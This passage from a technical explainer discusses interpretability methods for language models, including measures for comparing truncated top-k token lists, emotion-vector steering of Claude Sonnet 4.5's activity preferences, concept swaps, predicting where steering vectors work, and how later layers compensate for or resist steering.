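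If the model is still available, it's better to score every token from either list in both runs. Two top-20 lists have at most 40 different tokens, well within the 128 that vLLM's logprob_token_ids setting allows.

For logs that contain only ranks, there are measures designed for truncated lists. Suppose the top five tokens after "Anna began to" are "run", "cry", "scream", "back" and "shake", and ablating fear changes them to "run", "laugh", "back", "cry" and "walk". *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) recommends rank-biased overlap for such comparisons, because it gives the top ranks more weight and accepts lists with different members. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives this formula for lists of length k:

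RBO = (1 − s) Σ A_d s^(d−1), summed over d = 1, …, k

A_d is the share of the top d tokens that the lists have in common, and s, here 0.8, controls how quickly the weight falls with depth. In the example, A_d is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 3/5 for d from 1 to 5, which gives a score of 0.45. Two identical top-5 lists would score only 0.67 because the sum stops at five, so 0.45 should be compared with 0.67. Two identical top-20 lists would score 0.99.

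Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in a different order. *An LSH Index for Computing Kendall's Tau over Top-k Lists* (2014) uses a version for truncated lists that ranks a missing token below all the listed ones and ignores pairs whose order is unknown in one list. The two lists above have seven different tokens between them, and 8 of the 21 possible pairs are in a different order. Seven of those eight pairs include a token missing from one list. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) criticises this kind of measure for depending so heavily on tokens that appear in only one list. Neither measure uses probabilities, so both would show no change in the customer-support example.

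### Emotions and preferences

The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues avoids the problem of truncated lists because its result depends on only two tokens. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful tasks to unsafe ones, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether it would prefer activity (A) or activity (B). They started the model's reply with an opening bracket and compared the logits of "A" and "B" as the next token. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions.

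From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured projections on the emotion vectors at the activity's tokens in the middle layers. Across the 64 activities, the Elo score correlated with the projections on "blissful" (0.71) and "hostile" (−0.74).

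The steering test split the activities into two groups of 32, added an emotion vector at the tokens of one group's activities but not the other's, and repeated all the questions. The vector's strength was 0.5, meaning half the average length of a hidden state at that layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into one that the activity wins 77 percent of the time, and a loss of 303 points reduces its chance to 15 percent.

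The team tested 35 emotion vectors this way. Vectors whose projections had correlated more strongly with preference shifted it more when added, and in the same direction (r = 0.85). So in this case the correlations predicted the effects well, at least in the layers where steering worked.

The tests of the 35 vectors aren't independent, though. How well an emotion's projection tracked preference depended largely on how pleasant a language model rated the emotion (r = 0.76), so much of the result may come from a single direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions.

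The strength of the steering is a bigger concern. When the team steered the model with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked it to describe the fraud activity, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength in the main experiment, the reply was about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212-point gain could arise because the steered model no longer responds to the option's content.

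The published projections of the 64 activities on "blissful" run from −0.019 to 0.038. If they are on the same scale as the steering strengths, a strength of 0.5 is almost nine times the width of that range. The experiment shows that the vector can change the model's choices, but it is weaker evidence about how much ordinary variation in the projections affects them.

The Elo scores also depend only on which letter had the higher logit. Logging the top-k list at the opening bracket would show how far the margin between "A" and "B" moved, even for pairs where the choice stayed the same.

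### Swapping one concept for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests concepts by swapping them. For a concept s in the state and a replacement t, the calculation puts their two Jacobian-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and finds how much of each the state contains:

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the state is (2.3, 0.4), then c is (2, 0.5), because 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4). The swapped state is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6). In a real model, the swap doesn't change the part of the state outside the plane of the two vectors.

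The team used the verbal report test described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinks of an item from a category and names it. They swapped the item in the hidden state for another from the same category that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across the 14 categories, the swap brought the new item into the top five predictions in 88 percent of trials.

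As with the correlation between lens scores and logits, part of this success is built into the method. So the team also made concept vectors in a more ordinary way, by recording the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which is the closest combination of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

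The same split worked for multi-step questions. Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed the top prediction from "8" to "6". For 90 such questions, the team made a vector for each unstated middle step from prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space component of these vectors, built from 25 lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of their variance.

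| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Multi-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row controls for the possibility that changing the remainder might lead later layers to compute the new concept and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. The team blocked that route by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. The remainder's effect almost disappeared, so most of that effect went through the J-space.

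In the naming task, the team rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6 to 7 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling makes it almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original vector. The 59 percent therefore measures the component's effect at equal size, not its share of the effect in an ordinary run.

The injected-thought version gives some reassurance on this point. The team used the planted-thought prompt described earlier and added either the J-space component or the remainder at the tokens of the user's message. The J-space component led the model to report the concept almost as often as the pure lens vector did, while the remainder rarely did so even at several times the strength. With the clamp, the remainder's effect fell nearly to zero.

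Adding the vector for "lightning" to the user's message made the model name lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in the reply. Top-k lists from the start of the reply would therefore not have shown the change.

Swaps also fail fairly often. The team exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of France or the language its people speak. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had a weak projection on its lens vector before the swap, and number words did worst. The logged projection therefore helps predict whether a swap will change the top-k list.

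A recorded top-k list can also improve an ablation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, they kept the vectors for any token in the unmodified model's top ten predictions. Otherwise the ablation could have changed the output just by removing the word the model was about to write.

### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a way to predict whether steering will change the next token. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first at a given layer. Billa tested it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 24 concept families (23 on some models). Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood".

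For each family, Billa took the difference between the average hidden state on prompts with the target answer and the average on prompts with the other answer. Adding this difference to the hidden states of the second group showed how much it raised the target's probability. Families with higher peak logit-lens accuracy across layers tended to have larger maximum rises, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on the five models.

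A decodable concept is output-aligned only if the unembedding matrix W_U turns its direction into a higher score for the right token. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe classified examples from five broader families with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, but the logit lens never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to 15. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

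Billa suggests that a probe given 2,304 numbers can separate almost any two groups. The direction it finds may have little to do with how the model produces words.

The steering direction's own vocabulary readout helps explain some exceptions. For Europe and Asia on Gemma-2-2B, the target token ranked third in that readout, and steering raised its probability by about 0.20. For even and odd numbers, the target token ranked below 13,000th, and steering hardly changed its probability, even though the logit lens was right on about 27 percent of those prompts.

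The high correlations partly reflect families where the logit lens never gives the right answer and steering has no effect. Without the families scoring 0.1 or less, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 on three of the models but only 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B. Those two figures come from 9 and 12 families, too few for either to be statistically significant. All the answers were single tokens, so the results don't show whether the measure works for concepts that take a phrase to express.

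The measure also covers only the next token. In the emotion experiment, the steered tokens came several words before the answer, so attention had to carry the effect forward. A concept with low logit-lens accuracy could still change a later prediction through attention.

### Pushes outside the normal range

One objection to steering evidence is that steering may create states unlike any the model normally produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt can produce, including when the steering vector is a difference of averages. This result by itself is weak support for the objection, because it also holds for tiny changes that make no practical difference.

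Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared natural states with states changed by three common methods, one of which moves states along a difference of averages. The changed states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Even copying a single ordinary value from one state into another can produce a state unlike the natural ones. For example, if a concept's states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre.

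Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others are serious because the changed state can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer, so the top-k list changes as predicted but for the wrong reason.

A joined log shows the range of projections that occur in ordinary text. Steering within that range, and checking that the effect grows steadily from small pushes, gives better evidence than one large push. Logging the top-k lists for unrelated prompts also helps. Billa did this for 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and found that longer steering vectors disturbed the predictions on those prompts much more (rank correlation 0.96).

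Using the same steering strength for every prompt may still be a mistake. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering must be strong enough to overcome what the model was already likely to predict, and that the strength needed could vary a lot between prompts.

### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can also reduce the effect of the change. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed circles of nearby states through several layers of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found regions, which they call basins, where the layers bring neighbouring states closer together. Small differences grow at the boundaries between basins. Artificial states made to resemble natural ones were easy to distinguish at first, but behaved more like natural states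 as they passed through more layers.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, hidden states from refusals and from compliant replies fell into separate basins along the refusal direction. Moving the state at just one position into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. A push that stops short of the boundary might barely change the top-k list, while a slightly stronger one changes it completely. Adjusting the strength for each state so that it landed in the basin for Chinese made the model write 4 percent more Chinese tokens and 19 percent fewer others than a fixed strength did.

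A model can also compensate over the course of a reply. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that models steered off topic sometimes interrupted themselves with phrases like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly in 3.8 percent of cases, and smaller models did so less often. Removing 26 sparse-autoencoder features lowered the rate of repeated attempts by 25 percent. The first top-k list after steering could therefore show a large effect that is absent from the finished answer.

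After ablating a concept, a researcher can check whether the model rebuilds it by logging the projection again at later layers. If the projection returns, a small change in the top-k list is weak evidence about whether the model needs the concept. Clamping the projection at every later layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did, prevents the rebuilding.

### When the list doesn't change

If changing the hidden state leaves the top-k list unchanged, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong layer. Billa tried to move Gemma-2-2B's answers from London to Paris. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, didn't change the text, but steering at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The best layer can also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a concept's lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but in later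 layers to name it.

The position can be wrong, as Shafran and Geva's example with the coloured boxes showed. The direction may also not be the one the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one possible reason why swapping number words so often failed. The other is that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space.

A null result is more convincing if the same change has an effect on a related task. In the line-break experiment described earlier, swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the next break. The same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it had to report the line's length. The swap therefore worked, and the line breaks didn't depend on those directions.
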